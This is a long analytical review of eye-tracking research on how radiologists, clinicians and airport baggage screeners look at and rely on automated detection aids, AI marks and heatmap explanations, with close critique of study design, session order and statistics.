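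False marks had the opposite effect from the one that automation bias would predict. On those 14 normal cases, readers recalled fewer healthy women with the AI than without it, and median specificity rose from 21% to 39%. One explanation is that the AI displayed a mark for any score of 10 or more out of 100. A reader who was already worried about a spot may find a score of 10 reassuring, even though the researchers counted the mark as a false alarm. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* shows a normal mammogram with three marks, two with scores of 35 and one with a score of 10. Six of the ten readers had marked something suspicious on it when they worked alone, and only two did with the AI.

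Average fixation duration in this study also fell, from 0.56 to 0.54 seconds, but accounts differ on which cases showed the drop. Taib and colleagues report it for cases with false marks in their conference abstract, while AuntMinnie reports it for cancers that the AI missed. The abstract is probably right, because Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, quotes the full *Radiology* paper's description of "a quicker, more superficial review of FP prompts", where FP means false positive.

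Readers made shorter fixations on the falsely marked cases but also made better decisions, so "superficial" may be too harsh a word. Readers may have recognised a harmless mark quickly and moved on. If the shorter fixations had occurred on the missed cancers, they would look like part of the reason readers missed them.

The readers' fixation rate is puzzlingly low, at about one every two seconds. People normally make about three a second. At about half a second each, the readers' fixations would fill only a quarter of the reading time. The researchers must have counted only a selected kind of look, perhaps steady gaze on particular areas, and left the rest of the readers' eye movements out of the score.

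### The order of the sessions

In all three studies, every reader did the two sessions in the same order, so any difference between the sessions could come from the aid, the order or both. People reading the same images again may remember some of them, know the software better or be less inclined to search thoroughly.

The gaze results fit this suspicion well. The Dutch and British readers had AI in the second session, and they covered less of the breast or made fewer fixations in it. Matsumoto and colleagues showed the boxes in the first session, and their readers covered less of the lungs in the second session, without them. If people search less the second time, AI would appear to narrow the search in the Dutch and British studies and widen it in Matsumoto's.

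The difference between aided and unaided reading combines the effect of the aid with the effect of reading the images a second time. The second-reading effect is added to the aid's effect when the aid is used in the second session, and subtracted when it is used in the first. With the aid, coverage was 1.5 percentage points lower in the Dutch study, which used the aid second, and 10.5 points higher in the chest X-ray study, which used it first. The scales are too different to calculate the two effects separately, but a fall in coverage on the second reading could explain the direction of both results even if the aid had no effect.

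Time on lesions rose with the aid in both studies, by 0.9 seconds when the aid came second and by 1.3 seconds when it came first. If the effects of the aid (*a*) and of reading second (*s*) were the same in both studies, *a* would be 1.1 seconds and *s* would be −0.2 seconds. That assumption is unrealistic for such different images, but order alone would have raised the time with the aid in one study and lowered it in the other. The finding that radiologists look longer at correctly prompted lesions is therefore much safer than any finding about coverage.

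Order is also a poor explanation for two other results. The Dutch radiologists sped up on low-risk cases but slowed down on medium-high ones, whereas familiarity should have made them faster on both. The chest X-ray readers reached the lesion 1.3 seconds sooner with boxes, although they had never seen the images before. The Dutch radiologists did not reach lesions any sooner with AI, probably because they had to click a button to see the marks.

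Familiarity with the cases is a particular concern in the Dutch study. The researchers took the unaided readings from an earlier project in which the same radiologists had read the same 150 mammograms in three different orders, so by the AI session they had already seen each case several times. Gommers replies that the radiologists never learned the diagnoses, that earlier research found no significant memory effect, and that studies with balanced orders also found better accuracy with AI. These are good reasons to trust the accuracy result, but the balanced studies do not establish that coverage would have fallen without this familiarity.

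In the chest X-ray study, readers who saw a box around a nodule in the first session might also have remembered its location two weeks later, which would have shortened their unaided search. The tracker also lost more data in the second session for two of the three radiologists. For one, all 96 recordings of correctly boxed lesions were usable in the first session, but only 74 were usable in the second. A recording counted as usable if it captured just over half of the gaze, so missing samples could have lowered coverage even in the recordings that remained. The third radiologist had nearly complete data in both sessions and still covered more when boxes were shown (a median of 74% against 62%), so lost data cannot fully explain the difference.

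Starting half of the readers with the aid and half without it would largely solve the problem, because *s* cancels when researchers average the two groups. Gommers reports a later experiment that randomised the order. Nine radiologists read 150 mammograms, again including many AI errors, without AI, with marks on request and with all marks visible from the start. On the 102 cases where the AI was right, AUC rose from 0.90 to 0.97 with either form of AI. On the 48 where it was wrong, AUC fell from 0.38 to 0.23 with marks on request and to 0.21 with marks visible from the start.

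An AUC below 0.5 means that radiologists tended to rate the normal cases as more suspicious than the cancers. They did so even without AI, because people often misread the cases that the software gets wrong. The percentages imply that nine of these 48 cases were cancers. Radiologists recalled these cancers in 22 of 81 readings without AI, 16 with marks on request and 10 with marks from the start. The falls in AUC were significant after correction for multiple comparisons, but the differences in recall were not. Wrong AI output harmed performance in an experiment where order could not easily explain the harm, which makes the British result more believable. The researchers also recorded gaze and plan to analyse it.

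### Efficient search or automation bias?

A radiologist who searches less where the AI marks nothing saves effort when the AI is right and misses a cancer when it is wrong. The Dutch study included almost no cases in which the AI missed a cancer, while the main British result came entirely from such cases. The two groups of researchers could therefore have observed the same habit and given it different names. They based their interpretations of the reduced looking on accuracy, which rose in one study and fell in the other, rather than on the gaze data.

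Gommers and colleagues warn in the full paper that reduced coverage could increase the risk of missing cancers that the AI does not detect. In RSNA's *AI Helps Radiologists Spot More Lesions in Mammograms* (2025), Gommers argues that the risk of the AI giving wrong information is relatively low, because several studies have found that AI reads mammograms as well as radiologists do.

Whether that is enough depends on how many cancers the AI misses. In the Dutch study, sensitivity rose by about 6 percentage points for cancers that the AI rated very high risk. In the British study, it fell by 32 points for cancers that the AI missed. If both figures held in one clinic and *m* were the share of cancers that the AI missed, using it would find more cancers overall when

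6 × (1 − *m*) > 32 × *m*

which means when *m* is below about 16%. The calculation mixes different readers, software and kinds of average, and it ignores false alarms, so the exact figure means little. But the AI had missed 35% of the cancers in the British set and rated none of them low risk in the Dutch one. The sets fall on opposite sides of the line, so the two results need not conflict.

Cancer is rarer in ordinary screening than in either set. Hall (2025), in *Mammography Study*, quotes an editorial by the vision scientist Jeremy Wolfe, who puts the prevalence at about 0.4% in North American screening, compared with 50% in the Dutch set. Wolfe notes that people miss a larger share of what they are looking for as it gets rarer. The AI would also give most real examinations a low rating, so the quicker reading that Gommers and colleagues saw on low-risk cases would become the norm. That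 would save a lot of time, but any cancers the AI missed would be among the cases read quickly.

Experience with the software may add to the problem. According to Hall, the British readers had little experience with AI. In an editorial on the study, the radiologist Paola Clauser warned that people used to an AI that performs well might not notice if its performance changes after a software update.

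One radiologist in the chest X-ray study appeared to show clear automation bias in their decisions but not in their coverage. With the aid, this reader was right on 99% of the correctly boxed images but found only 2 of the 12 lesions in images where the aid drew no box, compared with 8 of the same 12 without the aid. On 12 normal images with a false box, correct judgements fell from 7 without the aid to 2 with it. Yet on the correctly boxed images, the only ones in the main gaze analysis, the reader's median coverage was higher with boxes (53%) than without them (47%). Someone who saw only the coverage figures might have concluded that the aid encouraged a more careful search.

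This radiologist covered less of the lungs than the other two in both sessions and read faster, at about 5 seconds an image. Low coverage may therefore help predict who is likely to defer to an aid, even if a change in coverage does not, but three readers are far too few to tell.

### Large losses with small changes in gaze

The fixation rate is an average over the whole reading, and only a few looks in each reading land on the cancer, so a small fall in the rate could mask a larger change in those few looks. The fall from 0.47 to 0.44 fixations a second amounts to about three-quarters of a fixation over a 25-second reading, which would otherwise seem much too small to explain the loss of four or five cancers out of 14.

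Suppose the lack of an AI prompt leads a reader to overlook the cancer in a third of these cases, and the reader makes two fewer fixations on it each time. The average then falls by two-thirds of a fixation per case, close to what Taib and colleagues recorded. A small change in the average can therefore hide a decisive change in some cases.

Readers may also have made fewer fixations because they missed the cancers, since readers usually look back at a suspicious spot once they notice it. Controllers similarly keep looking at converging aircraft once they have spotted them. So even if the whole drop in fixations came from the overlooked cancers, that would not prove that readers had searched less beforehand.

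Gaze might not change if the AI affects the decision instead of the search. Suppose a reader rates suspicion from 0 to 100 and recalls anyone above 50. Of 14 cancers, five get ratings between 51 and 59, five get higher ratings and four fall below 50. The reader recalls ten, or 71%. If the reader subtracts ten points from every rating because the AI marked nothing, five more cancers drop below 50 and sensitivity falls to 36%, even if the reader looks at the same places for the same time.

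A general reluctance to recall would have a similar effect and would also raise specificity on normal cases, as happened in the British study. Since the AI session always came second, that reluctance might have had nothing to do with the AI. If readers had become more reluctant in general, they should also have missed more of the 26 cancers that the AI marked correctly, whereas readers responding to the AI should have missed more cancers only where it gave no mark or a low score.

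To learn how much of the loss comes from the search, researchers would have to examine each missed cancer. In the British study, ten readers each read 14 cancers that the AI got wrong, for a total of 140 readings. The medians suggest that readers found roughly 45 fewer cancers with AI than without it. If they never looked at most of those 45, the AI had narrowed their search, and having them search the image before seeing any AI output might help. If they looked at most of them for a second or more and still sent the woman home, searching first would help only if they also committed to an answer before seeing the AI output.

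## Whether clinicians use heatmaps and other AI explanations

A mark on a mammogram shows a radiologist where the AI found something suspicious, but not why. Many medical AI systems therefore add an explanation. This may be a list of the measurements that most affected the result, or a saliency heatmap, a colour overlay meant to show which parts of an image influenced the result. One argument for explanations is that they help clinicians reject bad advice. Nagendran and colleagues describe the usual reasoning, in which a clinician who receives an unsafe recommendation reads the explanation, notices a flaw or finds nothing that would justify such unusual advice, and rejects the recommendation.

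If explanations work this way, clinicians should look at them more when the advice is wrong, and those who look at them most should reject wrong advice most often. Looking more would not be enough on its own, because explanations can also make advice more convincing. Nagendran and colleagues cite an experiment in which advice influenced non-clinicians more when it came with an explanation, regardless of how good the explanation was.

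### Explaining drug doses in intensive care

In a simulated intensive-care room, 19 doctors each assessed six patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They chose hourly doses of intravenous fluid and of noradrenaline, a drug that raises blood pressure. A 60-inch screen beside the bed then showed an AI's recommended doses and four explanations. The researchers had written the recommendations themselves and made two of the six unsafe, with doses far too high or too low.

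One explanation stated how much better the AI rated its recommendation than the alternatives. The others showed the predicted change in the patient's risk of dying, the five pieces of patient data that most affected the recommendation, and the three past cases that most influenced the AI's training.

Doctors made an average of 962 fixations on the AI screen when the advice was unsafe and 704 when it was safe, a statistically significant difference. The averages for the explanations were 94 and 75, which were not clearly different. Nagendran and colleagues attribute almost all of the extra fixations to the recommendation. Doctors apparently noticed that the unsafe advice was odd, but did not clearly look more at the explanations to find out why.

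This is weaker evidence against explanations than it may seem. With unsafe advice, fixations on the explanations rose by 25%, compared with 37% for the whole screen. Given the published margins of error, the true difference could be anywhere from about 3 fewer fixations to about 41 more, a rise of over half. The researchers acknowledge that they had too few doctors to detect a difference in attention to the explanations.

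The fixation counts are also suspiciously high. At three fixations a second, 962 fixations would take more than five minutes. The average scenario lasted about that long, and doctors spent part of it examining the patient. The software probably split many steady looks into several fixations. If it did so equally for safe and unsafe advice, the comparison still holds, but the counts don't measure how many separate times the doctors looked.

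A more basic problem is that the explanations for a given patient were identical whether the advice was safe or unsafe. The researchers kept them the same because varying them would have required a larger experiment. Even a doctor who read the explanations carefully would therefore have found no new clue that the unsafe advice was wrong. The experiment could test whether doctors turn to explanations when advice looks wrong, but not whether an explanation that exposes a flaw would help them.

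Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025), in *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, report decisions from all 38 participating doctors, but only half provided usable gaze data. Doctors said they would stop the AI's doses in 83% of the unsafe cases (92% if requests for senior help are counted) and 29% of the safe ones. They did not look significantly more at the patient's chart or monitor after unsafe advice. They had already studied both to choose their own doses, and the unsafe doses were extreme, so many doctors could probably reject the advice just by comparing it with what they had prescribed.

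The doctors rejected most of the unsafe advice, so it is hard to test whether those who looked more at the explanations rejected more of it. The 19 doctors with gaze data saw 38 unsafe recommendations in total. If they failed to reject 17% of them, as the full group did, there would be only six or seven failures to compare with the rejections.

The researchers also measured how far the AI moved each dose:

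influence = (final dose − first dose) / (AI's dose − first dose)

A doctor who starts at 100 ml an hour, sees a recommendation of 300 and settles on 150 has an influence score of 0.25, because the dose moved a quarter of the way to the recommendation. Nagendran and colleagues found no strong evidence that this score was related to the number of fixations, for either safe or unsafe advice. The score could hide a relation because it doesn't reflect the absolute size of the dose change. With the same recommendation, a doctor who moves from 290 to 300 scores 1, while one who moves from 100 to 250 scores only 0.75.

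How much doctors looked at an explanation also didn't match how useful they rated it. They gave the past cases an average usefulness rating of 1.4 out of 4, compared with 3.2 for the explanations overall. Yet the past cases received 6.1 times as much gaze as their size would predict, while the ratios for the other three explanations ranged from 3.3 to 5.3. The past cases were mostly text, which takes longer to read than a chart, and doctors had to read them before they could tell that they weren't much help. Time spent on an explanation therefore partly reflects the effort of reading it.

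### Cues that send readers back to the X-ray

*Eye-Tracking Evidence That Verifiable Explanations Support Visual Evidence Checking* found a clearer change in gaze with another kind of explanation. Fifty-six medical students and doctors judged whether 24 chest X-rays showed fluid around the lungs. The AI's advice was wrong for 6 of them. Half of the participants could open a card that named a part of the X-ray to check and described the signs to look for there. The card contained no heatmap or second opinion.

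When the advice was wrong, people who had the card averaged 8.52 cross-checks between the advice and the X-ray, compared with 6.04 for people without it. They also looked at the X-ray for 5.12 seconds, compared with 4.26. The study's statistical model implies that the card raised cross-checks by about 36% when the advice was wrong and about 17% when it was right. The share of time spent on the X-ray hardly changed, because people with the card took longer to decide overall.

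The extra looking made little difference to the answers. People rejected 56.5% of the wrong advice with the card and 51.2% without it, and random guessing would have rejected half. With 28 people in each group, the difference is about nine rejections out of 168, and the researchers do not treat it as evidence of better diagnosis. The card apparently led people to look at the X-ray again, but many still could not tell whether it showed fluid.

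Each X-ray always came with the same advice, so people may have looked longer at the wrongly labelled X-rays partly because those images were harder to read. This does not undermine the comparison between people with and without the card, since both groups saw the same X-rays.

### A dental overlay that could be switched off

In *Expert gaze as a usability indicator of medical AI decision support systems*, Castner, Arsiwala-Scheppach and colleagues (2024) recorded 22 dentists looking for decay in dental X-rays. Each dentist saw ten images with AI support and ten without. The software coloured its findings on the X-ray, listed them beside it and marked them on a map of the teeth. The dentists could switch the colours on and off.

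On average, they first switched on the colours 44% of the way through viewing an image and kept them on for about 24% of the viewing time. They seem to have searched the X-ray themselves and then used the AI as a second opinion. With AI support, the median time looking at the panels around the X-ray rose from 2.3 to 5.5 seconds, while time on the X-ray itself did not change significantly.

Across the images with AI support, the dentists' gaze moved 912 times from the list of findings to the X-ray and 896 times in the other direction, or about ten moves per image. This looks like dentists reading each finding and checking the tooth, though some of the moves may have been part of correcting the report, since dentists could also edit the AI's findings. Castner and colleagues see the moves as a possible sign of poor design, because the moves interrupt an expert's search, and suggest placing the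 information closer to the X-ray.

Some of the recorded gaze moves between areas may not have happened. The researchers extended each area by 3 degrees, nearly 4 cm at the dentists' viewing distance, and counted a fixation where two areas overlapped as a look at both. Without AI support there was no list, but they still recorded 258 moves between the X-ray and the place on the screen where the list would have been, or about 1.5 per image.

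The gaze data also can't show whether dentists caught the AI's mistakes, because Castner and colleagues did not compare correct and incorrect findings. An earlier analysis of the same trial found that dentists detected more decay with the AI, without a fall in specificity. They could have done this by checking the findings carefully or by accepting findings that were mostly right.

### Separating the overlay from the tissue

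Gaze studies of heatmaps seem to be rare. The closest recent studies used boxes or outlines, and do not show whether readers looked at the overlay, the tissue beneath it or both. An eye tracker cannot distinguish these for heatmaps either, because a heatmap lies over the tissue it marks, like the boxes in the study by Matsumoto and colleagues.

The way software makes heatmaps adds to the difficulty. A common method, Grad-CAM, starts from the internal maps that an image-recognition network computes, each of which responds to some pattern at different places in the image. It combines them into a heatmap *H*:

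*H* = max(0, Σₖ *α*ₖ*A*ₖ)

Here *A*ₖ is one of the internal maps, and the weight *α*ₖ is the average rate at which the AI's score for a diagnosis changes as the values in that map change. The software then stretches *H* over the image and typically colours the highest values red. The internal maps are usually much coarser than the image, so a red patch can cover a small abnormality and a lot of healthy tissue. The patch shows where the influential patterns were but not how the AI interpreted them.

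In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues (2025) recorded the eye movements of 76 dermatologists as each judged whether 16 skin lesions were melanomas or harmless moles. In one session, they saw the AI's diagnosis alone. At least two weeks later, they saw the same images with the diagnosis, a written explanation and outlines around the relevant features. Their average accuracy was 79.9% without explanations and 82.7% with them. Because the explanations always came second, practice or familiarity could account for some of that improvement.

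Dermatologists made more fixations when they disagreed with the AI, whether or not they had an explanation:

| | Fixations when they agreed | Fixations when they disagreed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis only | 14.2 | 19.6 | 5.4 |
| Diagnosis and explanation | 16.7 | 22.7 | 6.0 |

Clinicians made two or three more fixations when the AI gave explanations, whether they agreed or disagreed with it, as one would expect with more on the screen. Disagreement came with about the same number of extra fixations with or without explanations. When Chanda and colleagues examined only the cases that the AI got wrong, they found no significant difference between the two sessions. They report only total fixations per image, so we cannot tell from their results how many of the extra fixations were on the skin.

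Researchers could learn more by placing some overlays on healthy tissue and comparing how long people look at the same patches with and without colour. In this invented example, colour adds one second to healthy tissue and two seconds to abnormal tissue:

| Patch of the image | Time without colour | Time with colour | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy tissue | 0.5 s | 1.5 s | 1 s |
| Abnormal tissue | 2 s | 4 s | 2 s |

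If colour attracts the eye equally in both places, it accounts for one second of each increase. The other second on the abnormal patch must depend on the tissue, so the readers had taken in something about it. Another option is to show the heatmap beside an unmarked copy of the image, so that the eye tracker can record gaze on each separately. But readers then have to find the same spot in both pictures, which adds eye movements that an overlay would not require.

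### Heatmaps that reduced biased decisions

AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes a 2026 study by Filippo Pesapane and colleagues in which heatmaps seemed to help considerably. Six radiologists read 200 mammograms without AI, then with an AI's recommendations, and finally with the recommendations and Grad-CAM heatmaps. At least a month separated the sessions. Without telling the radiologists, the researchers shifted 30% of the recommendations by one category on a scale of suspicion, making them wrong but plausible.

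In half of the altered cases, radiologists saw the AI's advice before making a decision. They followed the wrong advice in 65 of 180 readings (36.1%) without heatmaps and 32 of 180 (17.8%) with them. In the other half, radiologists answered before seeing the advice. They then changed a correct answer to match the wrong advice in 33.9% of readings without heatmaps and 17.2% with them. The changed answers are better evidence of the AI's influence, because a radiologist who saw the advice first might have made the same mistake without it.

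The study apparently did not record gaze, since AuntMinnieEurope's detailed account mentions no eye tracking. The fall in errors therefore doesn't show that radiologists examined the tissue more closely. They may have rejected the AI's advice because the heatmap looked implausible, without studying the tissue underneath.

The heatmaps also always came last, after the radiologists had seen each mammogram twice and had more experience with the AI. The effect may be smaller than the raw figures suggest. In the counts for advice shown first, the odds of following wrong advice were 62% lower with heatmaps, but the reduction was 44% in the researchers' adjusted model. A 44% reduction in the odds from the original rate of 36.1% would leave about 24% of readings biased, instead of 17.8%.

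Altering the recommendations may have made the heatmaps more helpful than they would be in practice. If the heatmaps still reflected the AI's original output, some would have conflicted with the altered advice. When an AI makes its own mistake, the heatmap comes from the same calculation, so it may seem to support the mistake.

Other studies found smaller benefits or none. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a review, reports that clinicians generally rate heatmaps favourably. But in one study it covers, 35 neurosurgeons were 82.5% accurate alone, 87.7% with AI and 88.5% with AI and heatmaps. Of the changes they made after seeing the explanations, 31% were wrong. In *Exploring clinician interpretability of AI decision support systems for surgical anatomy recognition*, however, surgeons rated heatmaps the least effective type of explanation, and one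 complained that they do not show how confident the AI is.

An experiment with deliberately biased AI more directly tests whether explanations help people reject bad advice. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*, clinicians were 61.7% accurate with the biased advice alone and 63.9% accurate when it came with explanations, which was not a significant difference. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a study of people reading X-rays, accuracy generally fell when participants saw a heatmap and rose again when they saw the AI's diagnosis and its confidence. A heatmap without a diagnosis may draw readers' attention to an area without showing what is wrong there.

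Pesapane's results are compatible with those from the intensive-care simulator because the two studies made different comparisons. Pesapane's team compared decisions with and without heatmaps. Nagendran and colleagues gave every doctor explanations and compared how much the doctors looked at them, so they could not measure how many errors the explanations prevented. A reader can take in a large coloured patch at a glance, partly through peripheral vision, so a heatmap could change a decision without attracting many fixations. The simulator's unsafe doses were also extreme and doctors usually rejected them, whereas the altered mammogram recommendations were only one category off, so explanations had more opportunity to help.

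A study like Pesapane's that recorded gaze and balanced the order of the sessions could help explain why errors fell. If heatmaps lead radiologists to check the tissue, those who reject wrong advice should look longer at the relevant part of the breast, including when the heatmap is switched off. If radiologists reject advice because the heatmap looks wrong, they may need only a brief look at it.

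## What gaze studies show about baggage screeners and automated detection

Airport screeners decide from an X-ray image whether a bag can pass or needs a further search. The review *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* (Donnelly, Muhl-Richardson and colleagues, 2019) reports that they often take only about six seconds, which is enough time for about eighteen fixations. Objects in the image overlap and show through one another. Most explosives appear orange, but so do food and fabric. Guns and knives appear blue, like many harmless metal objects. Screeners also have little idea where to look first, because the contents of a bag are less predictable than the anatomy in a chest X-ray.

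Real threats are extremely rare. Huegli, Merks and Schwaninger (2022) explain in *Benefits of Decision Support Systems in Relation to Task Difficulty* that airports insert pictures of weapons into the images of real bags and run covert tests, which raises the share of bags with an apparent threat to about 2–4%. Many airports also use software that highlights possible explosives. The systems the paper describes catch 75–90% of explosives and raise false alarms on 6–20% of other bags. Suppose that one bag in 1,000 contained a bomb, and that the software caught 80% of bombs and marked 10% of harmless bags. Among 10,000 bags, it would mark 8 of the 10 with bombs and about 1,000 harmless ones. Some airports send every marked bag to a second search, while at others the screener first decides on screen whether the mark is right.

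### Marks on one place and verdicts on the whole bag

A screener can check a frame around a suspicious block by examining the block, although that does not help to find a knife elsewhere in the bag. If the software shows only the word "threat", the screener has to search for the object. A "clear" verdict is the hardest to verify, because it takes a search of the whole bag. These differences suggest what an eye tracker should record:

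| Software output | Gaze of a screener who relies on it | Gaze of a screener who checks it |
|---|---|---|
| Frame around an object | Goes quickly to the frame, with few looks elsewhere | Examines the framed object, then searches the rest |
| "Threat", no location | Short search before rejecting the bag | Searches until the object turns up or the whole bag is covered |
| "Clear", or no frame | Short search before passing the bag | Searches as fully as without software |

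Cross-check rates are of little use here, since a verdict takes only one glance and a frame lies on top of the raw data.

Goh (2005), in *Effects of Automation Failures During a Visual Inspection Task*, recorded eye movements and compared an aid that drew a green circle around a possible target with one that drew a green border around the whole image. People with the circle spent longer inspecting the target, though they may have spent some of that time looking at the circle itself. When Goh took the aid away, people who had used one outperformed people who had never had one, especially if they had used the more reliable circle. Goh suggests that the longer inspection helped them learn to recognise targets, so looking longer at a marked place does not necessarily mean deferring to the aid.

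Other comparisons measured only performance. *Automation in visual inspection tasks* (Chavaillaz, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2018) tested 140 people and found better and faster detection with location marks than with verdicts. *The Effect of Differing Degrees of Automation and Reliability* (Liechty, 2019) showed people bags for between a quarter of a second and three seconds. Location marks helped more than "stop" or "pass" advice when the aids were 90% reliable, but this benefit disappeared at 60%. Liechty suggests that a reliable mark may let people double-check their decision within the marked area, which gaze recordings could confirm.

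Better detection does not prove that people trusted the marks. In online experiments, Li, Wolfe and Hulleman found that highlighting every item in a noisy display reduced errors, even though the marks did not indicate which item was the target.

### Looking at a knife and recognising it

McCarley, Kramer and colleagues (2004), in *Visual Skills in Airport-Security Screening*, had 16 young adults search bags for knives without an aid. They searched 300 bags in each of five sessions, and a fifth of the bags contained a knife. Each person searched for the same four knives in the first four sessions and for four new ones in the fifth. A fixation counted as a look at the knife if it landed within 2 degrees of a rectangle around the knife.

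| | First session | Fourth session | Fifth session (new knives) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knives that people looked at | 69% | 66% | 69% |
| Detected, if they looked | 77% | 89% | 85% |
| Detected, if they did not look | 54% | 61% | 56% |
| Average time to clear a harmless bag | 3.9 s | 2.1 s | 2.5 s |

Practice made people better at recognising knives they looked at, but no more likely to look at them. Recognition fell slightly when new knives appeared, so some of the skill was specific to the familiar ones. *Visual Search in Airport-Security Screening*, which compared professional screeners with students, similarly attributes the screeners' higher accuracy to experience rather than to the number of fixations.

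By their fourth session, practice had cut the time McCarley's participants spent on harmless bags to little more than half, while the share of knives they detected rose from 71% to 80%, with no more false alarms. Fewer looks therefore do not necessarily mean less careful checking. The result also supports the suspicion that radiologists in the mammography studies searched less in their second session partly because they had already done one.

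The experiment casts doubt on the idea that a missing look is strong evidence of a missed object. The published percentages imply that about a quarter of the detected knives had no recorded look. Lucky guesses cannot explain this, because people raised false alarms on only 4–5% of harmless bags. The knives spanned between 2.7 and 6.1 degrees of visual angle lengthwise, so people could probably recognise some of them in peripheral vision.

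In the fourth session, people had looked at about 74% of the knives they detected and 38% of those they missed. They had therefore failed to look at about 62% of the missed knives and 26% of the detected ones, a ratio of about 2.4 to 1. That is much weaker evidence than the 25 to 1 ratio in the earlier invented example of a small number on a crowded display.

People had nonetheless looked at many of the knives they missed, as radiologists had with nodules. Donnelly and colleagues report that such misses are more common when bags are cluttered and when targets are rare. Overlapping objects are hard to separate, so people may look straight at a weapon without working out its shape. When targets are rare, people look at fewer objects, take longer to reach the target and recognise it less often when they do look at it. Because a fifth of the bags in McCarley's experiment contained knives, it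 probably underestimates how often airport screeners look at a weapon and miss it.

The review also gives a reason not to require a fixed number of looks. A screener can clear an almost empty tray from a first impression of how little it contains. An automated score that ignored clutter would count these quick decisions as neglect.

### When the software marks the wrong object

In *Effects of false alarms and miscues of decision support systems*, Huegli, Chavaillaz and colleagues (2025) tested 112 professional screeners and analysed data from 99. The screeners looked for bombs, guns and knives using simulated software that framed possible explosives. They had up to 15 seconds per bag and had to click on any object they considered a threat.

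For every group, the software framed 48 of the 64 bombs and made 32 wrong marks. In one group, all the wrong marks were on harmless bags. In another, they were all miscues, where the bag held a gun or a knife outside the frame. A third group saw 16 of each.

Screeners in both groups that had miscues missed more knives, by about 8 percentage points averaged over all 32 knives. In the group with only miscues, 16 of the knives were in bags with a misplaced frame. If the harm was limited to those bags, detection in them fell by about 16 points. The effect on guns, which are easier to spot, was less consistent.

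The screeners recognised most of the misplaced frames as wrong, but many apparently checked the software's output correctly and still missed the knife. In the group that saw only miscues, every framed bag contained a prohibited item, so a screener who noticed the pattern had good reason to keep searching after dismissing the frame.

This experiment measured detection, response time and acceptance of the marks, but not gaze. Some screeners may have stopped searching after they dismissed the frame, and others may have looked at the knife without recognising it. Response times did not differ between the groups, which is evidence against screeners generally stopping early. But a screener could take the same total time while spending more of it on the frame and less on the rest of the bag. Huegli and colleagues suggest using eye tracking to test whether miscues interfere with scanning or with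 detection.

The same uncertainty applies to bombs that the software fails to mark. In the 2022 experiment, Huegli and colleagues hid 16 bombs in laptops and other electrical devices, and the software marked 12 of them with a frame. Screeners missed 60% of the unmarked bombs when the devices were in separate trays and 82% when they were inside bags. The researchers conclude that screeners relied too much on the software.

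That may be true, but these bombs were also very hard to recognise. Screeners using the software found only about half of all the bombs in trays, and a group without it found even fewer. The 60% of unframed bombs they missed is therefore close to what they might have missed unaided. The 82% figure for bags has no comparable baseline, because nobody searched for devices inside bags without the software. Screeners also ignored 42% of the correct frames in trays and 54% of those in bags, so they were not following the software blindly.

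In the 2025 experiment, where the bombs were easier to recognise, the software framed only 75% of them but screeners found at least 90%, so they must have found at least 60% of the unframed ones. The software caught the same share of bombs in both experiments, so much of the difference in results probably comes from how recognisable the bombs were. Gaze data would help to separate the explanations, because screeners who trusted the absence of a frame should have looked less at the bomb, while those who could not recognise it might have studied it for several seconds.

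### Uncovering a bag with the mouse

Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey (2021), in *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*, measured search with a mouse-controlled window instead of an eye tracker. They analysed data from 45 novices looking for guns and knives. Each bag appeared in full for a fifth of a second and then turned grey. Participants moved the window, about 5 by 4 cm on the screen, over the bag to reveal one part at a time. They had 5 or 10 seconds for each bag. In half of the trials, an aid classified the whole bag with a red or green border, without marking a location.

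The aid was 85% reliable. In each block of 60 bags, it made eight false alarms and missed one weapon, so its "clear" verdicts were right 22 times out of 23 and its "threat" verdicts 29 times out of 37. People were 88.3% accurate without the aid and 86.3% with it. The aid lowered accuracy by leading people to reject more harmless bags. The published figures imply that they correctly cleared about 83% of harmless bags with the aid and 87% without it, but detected about 90% of the weapons either way.

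People uncovered less of the harmless bags when they had the aid. They uncovered more of the image on harmless bags than on bags with a weapon, by 22 percentage points without the aid and 18 points with it. One participant uncovered nothing on harmless bags when the aid was available.

People may have searched less because they relied on the aid's "clear" verdicts, but they could also have cut their search short by accepting its false alarms, which it gave for about a quarter of the harmless bags. Searching less could have caused few misses, because the aid overlooked only two weapons in each participant's session.

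Having people uncover parts of the image with a mouse is only a substitute for eye tracking. If participants sat about 60 cm away, the window was more than twice as wide as the area people see sharply, so the record does not show which object inside it they looked at. The method also blocks peripheral vision after the first glimpse, whereas McCarley's participants detected many knives without looking directly at them. Moving a mouse takes more effort than moving the eyes, which makes skipping a check more tempting and could exaggerate the aid's effect on search. However, the computer records exactly which parts of the bag were visible, and a person cannot have examined a part in detail without uncovering it.

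### How much rests on detection data

Zhou (2026) did not record gaze in *Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening*, so the only evidence of how carefully participants checked the aid's verdicts is what they said in interviews. Eighteen students saw verdicts and red rectangles from aids that were 70%, 80% or 90% reliable. Those with the 70% aid said they felt they had to check every "safe" image carefully, while those with the 90% aid said they were willing to follow its advice. That would be a sensible adjustment, since about 16% of the simple "safe" verdicts were wrong at 70% reliability and about 5% at 90%.

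Of the seven baggage experiments with automated aids, only Goh's recorded eye movements. Rieger and colleagues recorded uncovering, and the other five measured detection, response times and what people said. Those five give good evidence that aids change which threats people catch, but very little about how aids change checking.

Even the detection figures can be too high. Screeners at a checkpoint report a threat by pressing a button, without pointing to it, so they get credit for an inserted weapon even if they suspected a harmless object beside it. *Research on the Use of Eye-Tracking in Marking Prohibited Items* (2025) found that when ten trainees had to mark the object they meant, their true hit rates averaged 7 percentage points lower than the usual score. The paper proposes using an eye tracker to confirm that the screener was looking at the weapon. In a test with 30 people, however,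 the tracker's average error ranged from 41 to 106 pixels across the screens, or about 1 to 2.5 cm, which is too much for small items. Such a system could also deny credit to screeners who recognised a knife in their peripheral vision.

Researchers can record gaze at a working checkpoint. QUT (2024), an Australian university, describes an eye-tracking study of how screeners' problem-solving changes with experience. Passenger Terminal Today reports that the study followed 39 professionals on the job at an international airport. The study was not designed to test automated marks.

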